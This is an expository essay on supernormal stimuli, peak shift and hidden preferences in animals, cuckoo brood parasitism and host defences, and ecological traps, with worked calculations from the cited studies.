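Textbooks feature the red rod and the giant egg because animals responded to them more strongly than to the real thing. There is little reason to mention the flat eggs or blunt bills that did worse. Experimenters also choose what to build, usually starting from something the animal already responds to. The successful dummies show that an animal can respond most strongly to an object outside the range it meets in nature, but not how often a new object will have this effect. Writers chose contraception and sucralose for the argument about hidden motives in a similar way, by looking for cases where behaviour had departed from fitness.

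## Why natural selection leaves responses to unseen stimuli open

Natural selection shaped how gull chicks respond to real bills, but it did not determine how they respond to everything else, such as the striped red rod that some peck at hardest. Training leaves a similar gap. A pigeon trained to peck at one colour will often peck faster at a slightly different colour that has never earned it food. In both cases, the response to a new stimulus depends on how the animal's nervous system treats things that resemble those it already responds to.

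### Peak shift

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, usually less strongly the more they differ from it. Psychologists call this generalization, and a plot of response strength against the stimulus is called a generalization gradient. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a 1960 experiment in which Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to respond to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. The pigeons then responded most to tones near 1,000 hertz, and no more to distant tones than to silence.

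The peak can move if the unrewarded stimulus lies on the same scale as the rewarded one, an effect called peak shift. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a second wavelength, which differed from group to group. If the second wavelength was far from 550, the birds still pecked most at about 550. If it was close, they pecked most at a wavelength on the other side of 550, and the peak moved further the closer the two training wavelengths were.

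Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull had offered an explanation in the 1930s and 1940s. Reward produces a hump of excitation centred on the rewarded stimulus, non-reward produces a hump of inhibition centred on the unrewarded one, and the animal's response is the first minus the second. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale x and the unrewarded one at −1, and suppose that the inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as the excitation:

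response = exp(−x²/2) − 0.6 × exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| Stimulus (x) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Just to the right of 0, excitation hardly falls, because the top of a hump is nearly flat, but inhibition falls steeply. The response therefore rises to about 0.70 near x = 0.35 and then declines. Every stimulus between 0 and roughly 0.7 gets a stronger response than the rewarded stimulus. Moving the unrewarded stimulus to −2 brings the peak back to 0.13, and moving it to −3 brings it back to 0.02, which is the pattern Hanson found. The peak at 0.35 is only about 10% higher than the response at 0, and a stimulus as far out as 2 gets very little response.

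Subtracting humps does not explain how animals respond to intensity. When researchers vary the intensity of a light or sound, the response often keeps rising past the trained value, and no combination of bell-shaped humps produces that. Ghirlanda and Enquist instead measure how much two stimuli overlap in the sense organ, by multiplying the activity that each produces in a receptor and adding up the products over all receptors. Suppose the trained light activates two receptors at 0.4 and 0.2. Its overlap with itself is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.20. A brighter light that activates them at 0.8 and 0.4 has an overlap with the trained light of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.40, which is twice the trained light's overlap with itself.

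The unrewarded stimulus still affects the direction in which responding increases. In a 1975 experiment, one group of rats earned rewards for responding to an 87-decibel noise but not a 78-decibel one, and a second group had the opposite training. The first group responded more as the noise got louder, and the second responded more as it got quieter, so animals do not always prefer more of a thing.

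### One-sided selection

Selection can have the same effect as a trainer who withholds food. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that animals come to prefer exaggerated stimuli when selection penalises mistakes in only one direction. Suppose a bird wastes time sitting on an egg too small to hatch. Birds that prefer larger eggs will then do better, and since no giant eggs turn up in nests, no bird is worse off for preferring them. In the worked example, the undersized egg would be at −1 and the normal egg at 0.

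Ringed plovers may be an example. Their eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, but in a 1937 experiment the birds preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the brownish ground around the nest acts as the unrewarded stimulus, so that eggs are more attractive the more they contrast with it. The experimenters tried no other dummies, so this explanation is provisional. Learning can give a similar result. Male zebra finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like, and they prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

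Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed data from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. How the stimulus varied mattered more than whether the animals had learned the response or inherited it. Changing a light's wavelength redistributes roughly the same amount of stimulation among the receptors, and animals then respond most strongly to wavelengths close to the familiar one, though not much more strongly than to the familiar one itself. Changing its intensity adds or removes stimulation, and some new intensities then get a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

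### Responses that selection never tests

Staddon's explanation only works if there was something the animal's ancestors did better to avoid. In 1993 Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist published a more general argument that doesn't need this condition. A female bird has to recognise males of her own species. Many different nervous systems would do this equally well but respond differently to males that do not exist, such as one with a tail twice the usual length. Because no such male appears, a female who would find him irresistible leaves as many descendants as one who would ignore him. Selection can't favour either response, so mutations change the response at random over the generations, a process called drift. So many different males are possible that, at any given time, at least one would probably attract her more than any real male. If a mutation produces such a male, he will mate more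 often and his unusual feature will spread.

Arak and Enquist called such dispositions hidden preferences. These preferences, like the jumping spiders' readiness to mate with red males, need not involve a goal.

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, tested this reasoning in a simulation that can be read as a game between males and females. Each male has one of n possible appearances. For each appearance, each female has a number x between 0 and 1, which is the effort she puts into breeding when she sees it. Her payoff is x − x² and his is x, so her best effort is 0.5, but he would always benefit from more. The simulation ran for 15,000 generations with 100 of each sex and 1% mutants in each generation.

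With only one possible appearance, the females stayed at an effort of 0.5. With two or more, new appearances kept replacing old ones and the population never stabilized. Males usually manipulated females into giving more effort than was good for them. The more appearances were possible, the more effort the males got.

A mutation in this simulation replaces a response with a random number between 0 and 1, so a response that has drifted for long enough has an even chance of being above 0.5. If ten appearances are out of use, the chance that at least one of them would get a response above 0.5 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. An observer could therefore be almost certain that the females had a hidden preference without knowing which appearance it was for.

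That calculation assumes that each response drifts separately, which is impossible in a real brain. An eye with 1,000 receptors that are each either on or off can register 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, whereas Enquist and colleagues cite estimates of between 2³³ and 2⁵² bits for the storage capacity of the human brain. Animals therefore have to use the same connections for many stimuli. A mutation that makes an imaginary male more attractive will often change the response to real males too, and selection can act on that change.

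Enquist and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a small artificial neural network, in which simulated receptors pass signals through weighted connections to an output. Males still manipulated females, but less than before. Females reached the best effort when only they could evolve, while males became better at manipulation if the females could not evolve. William Rice got a similar result with male fruit flies when he prevented the females from evolving along with them. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at getting matings, and the females that met them died at a higher rate.

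### The dispute over simple networks

Arak and Enquist relied heavily on such networks. In 1995 the zoologists Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that models with so few units and connections may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals. They doubted that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely paralleled peak shift. They also suspected that the preference for symmetry Enquist and Arak had reported in 1994 came from how the model was set up.

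Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, rebuilt Enquist and Arak's 1994 model. Its network had a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each with three colour receptors, and had to distinguish a coloured pattern from a white one, a black one and a random one. The coloured pattern appeared in nine positions and in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. Networks and patterns evolved together, and the patterns became bright and symmetrical, as Enquist and Arak had reported.

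But animals see things at every angle, so Bullock and Cliff increased the number of orientations to sixteen. The patterns became much more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. Even patterns that started out with perfect mirror symmetry lost their structure. The networks had favoured complex symmetry only because the modellers had rotated the patterns in quarter turns. The colour depended on the accidental make-up of each network, and a pattern that started out solid green might end up solid blue.

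The objection about peak shift has a better answer, because Ghirlanda and Enquist show in *How training and testing histories affect generalization* that a simple network reproduces some detailed findings about animals, including how peak shift depends on whether the animal made mistakes during training. Using simple networks may also lead modellers to underestimate the problem. In simulations by Enquist and colleagues, networks with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate, since more receptors allow more kinds of stimulation. Those networks were still tiny, so they are weak evidence about real eyes.

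### Túngara frogs

Male túngara frogs attract females with a falling whine, to which they can add one or more short notes called chucks. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* (Chakraborty, Mangiamele and Burmeister, 2010) notes that a female can recognise her species from the whine alone but greatly prefers a whine with a chuck. Michael Ryan and his colleagues proposed in 1990 that this preference evolved before the chuck. *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (Sridhar, 2017) introduces their idea, called sensory exploitation, as a third explanation of female choice, alongside natural selection and runaway sexual selection, in which a preference and a male trait reinforce each other.

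The main evidence was that females of a related species, *Engystomops coloradorum*, preferred their own males' calls with three chucks added, although their males never chuck. In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) repeated the test with a single chuck, tested two more species, and compiled results from others. In each case, females chose between their own males' call with and without a chuck.

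| Frogs | Do males chuck? | Females choosing the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 |
| An unnamed *Engystomops* species | No | 6 of 19 |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 |

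Only the two groups whose males chuck showed a statistically significant preference for chucks, and *E. randi* significantly preferred the plain call. Ron concludes that the chuck and the preference for it evolved together. He suggests that the earlier result came from loudness, since three chucks nearly double the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call and frogs tend to prefer calls with more energy. About twenty females are too few to rule out a weak preference, and the Puyo result may reflect one. When Ron filled in values for the untested species at random, the result for the common ancestor became ambiguous. Still, the best-known example of a preference that evolved before its signal is now doubtful.

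Female túngara frogs prefer calls with more chucks, but the preference weakens as the number of chucks grows. *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males* (University of Texas at Austin, 2011) reports that females compare calls by the ratio of their chucks. A second chuck doubles the number, but a sixth increases it by only 20%.

### Swordtails

Male swordtails have a sword, a long coloured extension of the tail fin. Males of their close relatives, the platyfish, do not, but Alexandra Basolo found that female platyfish prefer males with artificial swords. As with the jumping spiders, though, the females' ancestors may have seen real swords. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, from 2013, places the origin of the sword in the common ancestor of the whole group, and platyfish lost it later. The preference could therefore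 be left over from ancestors whose males had swords.

Mollies are better evidence because they belong to a different genus. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord, 2026) describes an experiment in which female mollies watched videos of male mollies and preferred those with a digitally added sword. Ord thinks the females simply like large mates, and that a sword makes a male look larger without his having to grow a larger body. Male sailfin mollies get the same effect from a huge back fin, and male mosquitofish from a large reproductive fin. Someone who knew about the preference for size could have predicted that males would evolve something to make them look bigger, but not which fin it would be.

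### Zebra finches and leg bands

In the 1980s Nancy Burley reported that red leg bands made male zebra finches more attractive to females and green ones made them less attractive. Finches do not naturally have leg bands, so the preference seemed to have existed before the bands did. A preference for red was also plausible because males have red beaks. Parker (2018), in *An iconic finding in behavioral ecology fails to reproduce*, describes the result as one of the first hints of latent preferences, and it entered textbooks.

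Wang, Forstmeier and colleagues (2018), in *Irreproducible text-book "knowledge"*, counted the offspring of 730 banded birds in eight experiments on four captive populations. Band colour explained none of the variation in number of offspring in either sex. Their sample was larger than those of all 23 clearly supportive papers combined. Some of the experiments were not ideal, since four avoided red and green bands and in two the birds had paired up before they were banded. The researchers also measured offspring rather than mate choices, so they could have missed a slight attraction. But Burley had reported a large effect, with red-banded males having about twice as many offspring with their partners as green-banded males did.

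Seguin and Forstmeier (2012), in *No Band Color Effects on Male Courtship Rate or Body Mass*, had already found that band colour had average effects close to zero on how often males courted and how much they weighed. *Replication Failures Highlight Biases in Ecology and Evolution Science*, an article in The Scientist, quotes the biologist Leigh Simmons in Burley's defence. He suggests that diet, which affects colour vision in other finches, or the type of plastic might explain the difference. Parker replies, in effect, that anyone who believes in such a factor should identify it and reproduce the result. *Sex-Specific Audience Effect in the Context of Mate Choice in Zebra Finches* cites work on another red ornament, a feather on the forehead, which neither sex preferred in partners.

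### Predicting the direction

Arak and Enquist predict that some unseen signal will beat the familiar ones, but they don't predict which one, so the failure with leg bands does not refute them. It does show how little their argument supports any particular guess, even one as reasonable as red bands on a bird with a red beak.

Observers can better predict an animal's preferences when they know which stimuli it or its ancestors had to tell apart. The preference should shift away from the stimuli that were better avoided, and it should shift further when stimuli vary in intensity than when they vary in colour. The size of the shift is harder to predict. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports that chicks showed a smaller peak shift after learning to separate similar colours than after learning to separate very different ones, contrary to some predictions.

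An animal's preferences in one part of its life are a limited guide to its preferences in another. Biologists have often suggested that males evolve colours that match the food females already seek. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, selected simulated networks for preferring food of a certain colour and found that their preference for mates of that colour also increased, but only slightly and inconsistently.

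An animal's ancestry may be more informative about how it responds to unseen stimuli. Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, gave neural networks different evolutionary histories and then had them evolve to recognise the túngara frog's call. The networks all recognised this call equally well but responded differently to new calls. Those whose history was closest to the frogs' presumed ancestry best predicted how real females responded to the new calls.

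## Brood parasites and the recognition cues they exploit

Biologists made the red rods and giant eggs that gulls preferred to the real thing, but in nature some birds encounter eggs and chicks that have evolved to deceive them. A brood parasite lays its eggs in another bird's nest and leaves that bird, the host, to incubate them and feed the chicks. About 1% of bird species live this way, according to Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002).

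The common cuckoo is the best-known example. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female visits a host's nest for less than ten seconds, removes one egg and lays her own. The cuckoo chick hatches first and, within hours, while still naked and blind, pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks as it grows to six times their weight.

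Cuckoos that fool their hosts leave more descendants, so selection favours whatever gets past the host's recognition. This makes the novelty that hosts face adversarial, a word computer scientists also use for inputs that someone has searched for in order to fool an AI system. Other novel situations can trigger old responses by accident. Nobody designed the kibbutz nursery to dampen sexual interest, for example.

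Suppose that only one in a thousand possible changes to a chick's begging would make hosts bring more food. A single random change would almost certainly have no effect. But if 5,000 cuckoo chicks each begged in a different new way, the chance that at least one had an effective change would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and its descendants could inherit the change. A parasite's success is therefore weak evidence about how often a host would respond wrongly to new objects in general.

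Cuckoos' laying habits closely fit their hosts' defences. Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into the nests of reed warblers, small marsh birds whose nests cuckoos often use. The warblers were more likely to reject an egg if it looked unlike their own, if it appeared at dawn or before they had begun laying, or if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Real cuckoos lay very quickly, in the afternoon, during the host's laying period, and their eggs match the warblers' fairly well. Dunnocks don't reject foreign eggs, and the cuckoos that use their nests lay spotted brown eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones.

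### Begging like a whole brood

A cuckoo chick needs as much food as a brood of warblers but can display only one open mouth. In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone did not explain how much they feed cuckoos. When the researchers also played a cuckoo's begging calls through a loudspeaker, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a whole reed warbler brood had the same effect.

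A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood up to about 3.6 times, whereas a cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. To test whether the loudspeaker itself affected feeding, the researchers played the calls of a single warbler chick at ordinary nests, and feeding did not increase.

In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining what they see with what they hear. A cuckoo chick's single mouth is a weaker visual signal than a brood's several mouths, but the chick makes up for this with exaggerated calling, so it doesn't have to resemble a brood in every respect.

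Warbler chicks may call more slowly than a cuckoo chick because they would have to share any extra food. A warbler chick that doubled its calling would make all the extra effort, but its siblings would eat much of what the parents brought. A cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so it gets all the food.

The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which also evicts its nestmates, uses a visual signal. It has a patch of yellow skin on each wing, similar in colour to the inside of its mouth, and displays the patch when its foster parents bring food, according to Tanaka and Ueda's *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (2005). Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patches black. The patches don't look much like mouths to people, but the nest is fairly dark, and Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda argue in *Yellow wing-patch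 of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005) that the hosts mistake the patches for mouths.

The cuckoo's call and the wing patch both exploit signals that the host's own chicks use. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, distinguish this from sensory exploitation, in which a parasite uses a host sensitivity that plays no part in communication between parents and chicks. The extended reading fits these cases well, since parents that normally feed chicks in response to calls and open mouths also feed a foreign chick that supplies those cues.

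### Is a cuckoo chick a supernormal stimulus?

When experimenters reddened the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks, the parents fed them no more than the other chicks in the nest. This is evidence against biologists' earlier view that the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus, since hosts would then bring more food to a redder mouth. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that earlier experiments did not account for how birds see colour, so the question is not quite settled.

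Davies reports that reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick at about the same rate as an average brood of their own, although a supernormal chick should also make them work harder. They can feed faster for a while if someone adds chicks to the nest. Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, similarly concluded that selection has adjusted reed warblers' care to the needs of an average-sized brood. A cuckoo gets far more food than any one warbler chick, but apparently no more than a normal brood. Davies suggests that stimulating the hosts further might not benefit the cuckoo, because they might be unable to sustain the faster feeding.

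Cuckoo begging calls do not work on every bird either. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played them to barn swallows in north-eastern China. Cuckoos there had laid eggs in 62 of 373 nests of their main host, the Oriental reed warbler, but an earlier survey found none in 349 swallow nests. Male swallows fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow chicks or no playback, although the researchers had expected the calls to increase feeding. Females also fed less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

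The cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow ones, which may have contributed to the difference but does not easily explain why males fed less than they did with no playback. Tian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, a North American host of cowbirds, which are also brood parasites. A signal that evolved to exploit one host can therefore either increase or reduce feeding by species unfamiliar with it.

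Levaillant's cuckoos in West Africa show a similar specialisation. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that fledglings raised by the main host, the brown babbler, sound like brown babblers, but those raised by a secondary host, the blackcap babbler, mostly don't sound like their foster parents. Either the cuckoos have little ability to adjust their calls, or blackcap babblers will feed them anyway.

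### Why a bird that rejects eggs may feed any chick

Reed warblers reject many foreign eggs but never a cuckoo chick, even though it looks very different from their own chicks. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation based on how hosts learn.

Hosts learn what their eggs look like from the eggs in their nest when they first breed. If a cuckoo has laid there, a young host learns both its own eggs and the cuckoo's, and accepts both in later years. This is a disadvantage, but the host still accepts its own eggs. A host that learned to recognise chicks in the same way would see only the cuckoo chick, because it would already have removed the others. The host would then reject its own chicks every time it bred.

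A simplified calculation shows how many chicks a host could lose by learning from its first brood what its young look like. Suppose a host breeds once a year and raises four chicks, or none if a cuckoo uses its nest, and that cuckoos use 20% of nests. A host that accepts every chick raises an average of 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, chicks a year. A host that learns from its first brood has a 20% chance of learning to recognize the cuckoo instead and rejecting its own chicks in every later year. It would then lose those 3.2 chicks a year, so on average learning loses it 0.2 × 3.2, or 0.64, chicks in each later year.

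The benefit of learning is smaller. The host has an 80% chance of learning to recognize its own chicks, and it then meets a cuckoo chick in 20% of later years. By then its own brood is dead, so rejecting the cuckoo only gives it time to nest again. If the second attempt produces one chick on average, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.16 chicks a year. The gain would exceed the loss only if the second attempt produced more than four chicks on average. The parasitism rate does not affect this threshold, because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

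Learning to recognize its own chicks is safer for a host if the parasite grows up beside them, since a young host then sees both. Davies notes that parasitic chicks are more likely to resemble the host's in species where the two are raised together. For example, *Vidua* finch chicks share the nest with their hosts' young and have similar mouth markings.

Grim (2006) proposes a different explanation, the rare parasite hypothesis. Hosts that reject most foreign eggs rarely meet a foreign chick, so selection for recognising one is weak. Chick rejection should then evolve mainly in hosts that fail to reject the eggs.

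### Hosts that do reject chicks

Superb fairy-wrens in Australia very rarely reject cuckoo eggs, but they do abandon cuckoo chicks. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that fairy-wrens deserted 40% of nests containing a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests containing a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, while the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (Langmore, 2010) argues that the specialist's chicks evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks because the hosts were rejecting them.

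These findings fit Grim's hypothesis but are harder to reconcile with Lotem's, because the cuckoo chick is alone in the nest. Fairy-wrens reduce the risk of learning to recognize the wrong chick as their own by using other cues. One is the number of chicks, which a cuckoo that evicts its nestmates can't disguise. This cue is imperfect, since females sometimes abandon a lone chick of their own, as Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues note in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*. Using 20 years of observations and experiments in which they moved or removed chicks, they found that experienced females were better than new breeders at abandoning lone cuckoos and keeping lone fairy-wrens.

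Some hosts also recognize their chicks by sound. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens*, found that females call to their eggs and that the chicks later include parts of this call in their begging. When the researchers swapped eggs between nests, the chicks' calls resembled the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's, so the chicks had learned them before hatching. Adults responded less to recordings of cuckoos or of fairy-wrens from other nests than to recordings from their own nest. According to *Forging a New Link*, fairy-wren embryos have about five days to learn the call and cuckoo embryos only about two. A mother who compared chicks' begging with her own call would not have to rely on what her first chicks looked like.

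Fan-tailed gerygones, small birds in New Caledonia, are even better at rejecting cuckoos. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that 15 shining bronze-cuckoos hatched in the nests studied, and the hosts threw out all 15 within a day. The researchers never saw the hosts throw out their own chicks or a cuckoo egg. Lotem's argument may explain why reed warblers don't use their first brood to learn to recognise their chicks, but some birds have evidently evolved a safer way to recognise theirs.

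A host can also try to stop the parasite from laying. Feeney (2025) compared the calls that birds make against brood parasites with their ordinary alarm calls. Fairy-wrens and distantly related leaf warblers both use a whining call against parasites. In 22 of 23 other host species, a statistical classifier labelled more than 86% of the calls made against parasites as whining. The 23 species came from nine families, and their parasites included cuckoos, cowbirds and *Vidua* finches.

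### Evolutionary lag and equilibrium

Hosts might accept foreign eggs because they have not yet evolved a better response, which biologists call evolutionary lag. Alternatively, acceptance might be an equilibrium, meaning that rejecting more eggs would do the host more harm than good.

Cowbirds provide good evidence for evolutionary lag. Brown-headed cowbirds have spread through North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests, and they now meet forest birds that their ancestors seldom met. Davies reports that their old grassland hosts reject more eggs than these new hosts. Among the old hosts, species that lose more of their young to cowbirds also reject more eggs, but the new hosts show no such pattern. Many hosts would apparently do better to reject cowbird eggs, even after allowing for all the likely drawbacks.

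For reed warblers, accepting a cuckoo egg can be better than rejecting it. Davies and his colleagues estimated the results of each choice when the cuckoo egg closely matches the host's. An unparasitised nest holds four eggs, and a host that accepts every egg keeps all four. If a cuckoo has replaced one, a host that accepts is left with none of its own.

Rejecting leads to mistakes. At a parasitised nest, the warbler removes the wrong egg 30% of the time and saves none of its young. The other 70% of the time it removes the cuckoo egg and breaks an average of half an egg of its own, so it keeps 2.5. Its average is 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75. At an unparasitised nest, it throws out an average of 1.2 of its own eggs 30% of the time, so its average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8, or 3.64. If p is the proportion of nests that cuckoos use:

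accepting = 4 × (1 − p)

rejecting = 3.64 × (1 − p) + 1.75 × p

| Nests with a cuckoo egg | Average from accepting | Average from rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain as a whole) | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| 9% (Davies's study area, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.47 |
| 17% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 22% (Davies's study area, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.22 |

Rejecting a well-matched egg benefits warblers only if cuckoos lay in more than about 17% of nests. (Davies gives 19%, having rounded 3.64 to 3.6.) Warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which is evidence that the nest is likely to be parasitized, the warblers rejected the model egg 56% of the time. Cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying. If they laid on every visit, warblers would have done better to reject every time.

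Warblers also reject fewer eggs as cuckoos become rarer. At Wicken Fen in England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97, and rejection of poorly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this drop in rejection too fast for genetic change. In Australia, Feeney and Langmore (2015), in *Superb Fairy-wrens (Malurus cyaneus) increase vigilance near their nest*, report that cuckoos parasitized between 0% and 37% of fairy-wren nests, depending on the year. The fairy-wrens rejected chicks only when adult cuckoos were around.

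Parasites may even make rejection more harmful to hosts. Davies cites experimental evidence that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs. Magpies that accept an egg can raise some of their own young beside the cuckoo, so accepting may be better for them.

### Mistaken eggs and mistaken goals

A warbler that wanted only to leave as many descendants as possible, but had a real warbler's eyesight, would still sometimes raise a cuckoo. If cuckoos used 6% of nests and it had not seen one nearby, it would accept a well-matched egg to avoid throwing out one of its own. An observer who saw it feeding a cuckoo chick would therefore be wrong to conclude that it didn't care about having descendants.

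This defence is weaker once the chick is several times the size of its foster parents. A warbler that wanted descendants and understood what had happened would stop feeding it. Real warblers keep feeding it, so they either lack that goal or don't understand that the chick isn't theirs. Lotem's argument explains how selection could leave them with a rule to feed any chick in the nest, but it doesn't show that they have any goal.

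## Ecological traps and how populations adapt to them

A cuckoo chick's calls evolved because they made warblers bring more food, but most objects that mislead animals today do so by accident. People make roads, lamps and bottles for their own purposes, and some of these display a cue that an animal uses to find food, a mate or a place to live.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe an evolutionary trap as a situation in which people suddenly change an environment, a once reliable cue stops leading to its usual outcome, and animals that still follow it survive or reproduce less well. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which the cue guides habitat choice. Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps*, also apply the term "evolutionary trap" to animals that misjudge a new food or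 predator. Artificial light can create an evolutionary trap for newly hatched sea turtles, which find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon. Lamps on beachfront buildings can lead them inland, where few survive.

*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) distinguishes severe traps, in which animals prefer the worse habitat, from equal-preference traps, in which they have no preference. Suppose a pair must raise two young to replace itself, and that pairs raise 2.4 on average in good habitat and 1.2 in bad. In an equal-preference trap where half the pairs settle in each habitat, the average is 1.8, and the population shrinks by 10% a generation. In a severe trap where 80% of pairs choose the bad habitat, the average is 1.44, and the population shrinks by 28%.

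A trap can arise when a poor habitat becomes more attractive, when an attractive one gets worse, or when both happen. A bird that chooses a wood by its fresh green leaves will still choose it after foresters have sprayed the insects the bird eats.

### The evidence a claim needs

Finding many animals in a bad place does not show that they prefer it, because dominant animals may have taken the good territories and pushed the others out. Robertson and Hutto therefore ask for evidence of preference, such as which habitat migrants fill first in spring, where the dominant animals live, or what animals choose in an experiment that offers both habitats. Researchers also need to compare survival or breeding success with that in another available habitat, because a bird that raises only one chick may be doing as well as it could anywhere.

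Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that their own authors or later ones had presented as evidence of an ecological trap. Only eight included a reasonable measure of preference. Another 18 relied on the density of animals or nests, and five used artificial nests, whose sites no bird had chosen. Five papers met the full standard. Three of those had replicated study plots, and Robertson and Hutto rate the evidence in the other two as weak.

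The other forty papers may still describe real traps, since many of the researchers were studying something else. But a missing measurement can matter. Goldeneye ducks, for example, preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, as the trap idea would predict, but suffered no detectable harm from it. Ten years later, Hale and Swearer (2016) noted in *Ecological traps* that researchers had mostly studied behaviour in a few neighbouring patches. Such work provides little evidence about whether a trap makes a whole population decline.

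Two of the three well-replicated cases concern insects that mistake asphalt or oil for water. The third concerns the indigo bunting, a small North American songbird that likes forest edges. Weldon and Haddad (2005) cleared patches in forest and gave some of them a convoluted outline, with much more edge. Older males settled in the patches with more edge and were more likely to return to them. But birds in those patches raised fewer young, as did birds that nested close to an edge, presumably because edges also attract nest predators. The males' age and site loyalty are indirect measures of preference, but crowding is unlikely to explain either, because older males can usually get the territories they want.

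Other animals can also be the cue. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their own species are there.

### Beetles on beer bottles

The evidence for the most famous evolutionary trap is weaker than the evidence for the bunting trap. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with short brown beer bottles called "stubbies". WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that they put four bottles on open ground and saw six males mount them. None of the males left until the researchers displaced it, and one stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beer did not attract the males. Gwynne and Rentz thought the males were responding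 to the brown glass and the small bumps near its base, which reflect light much as a female's wing cases do.

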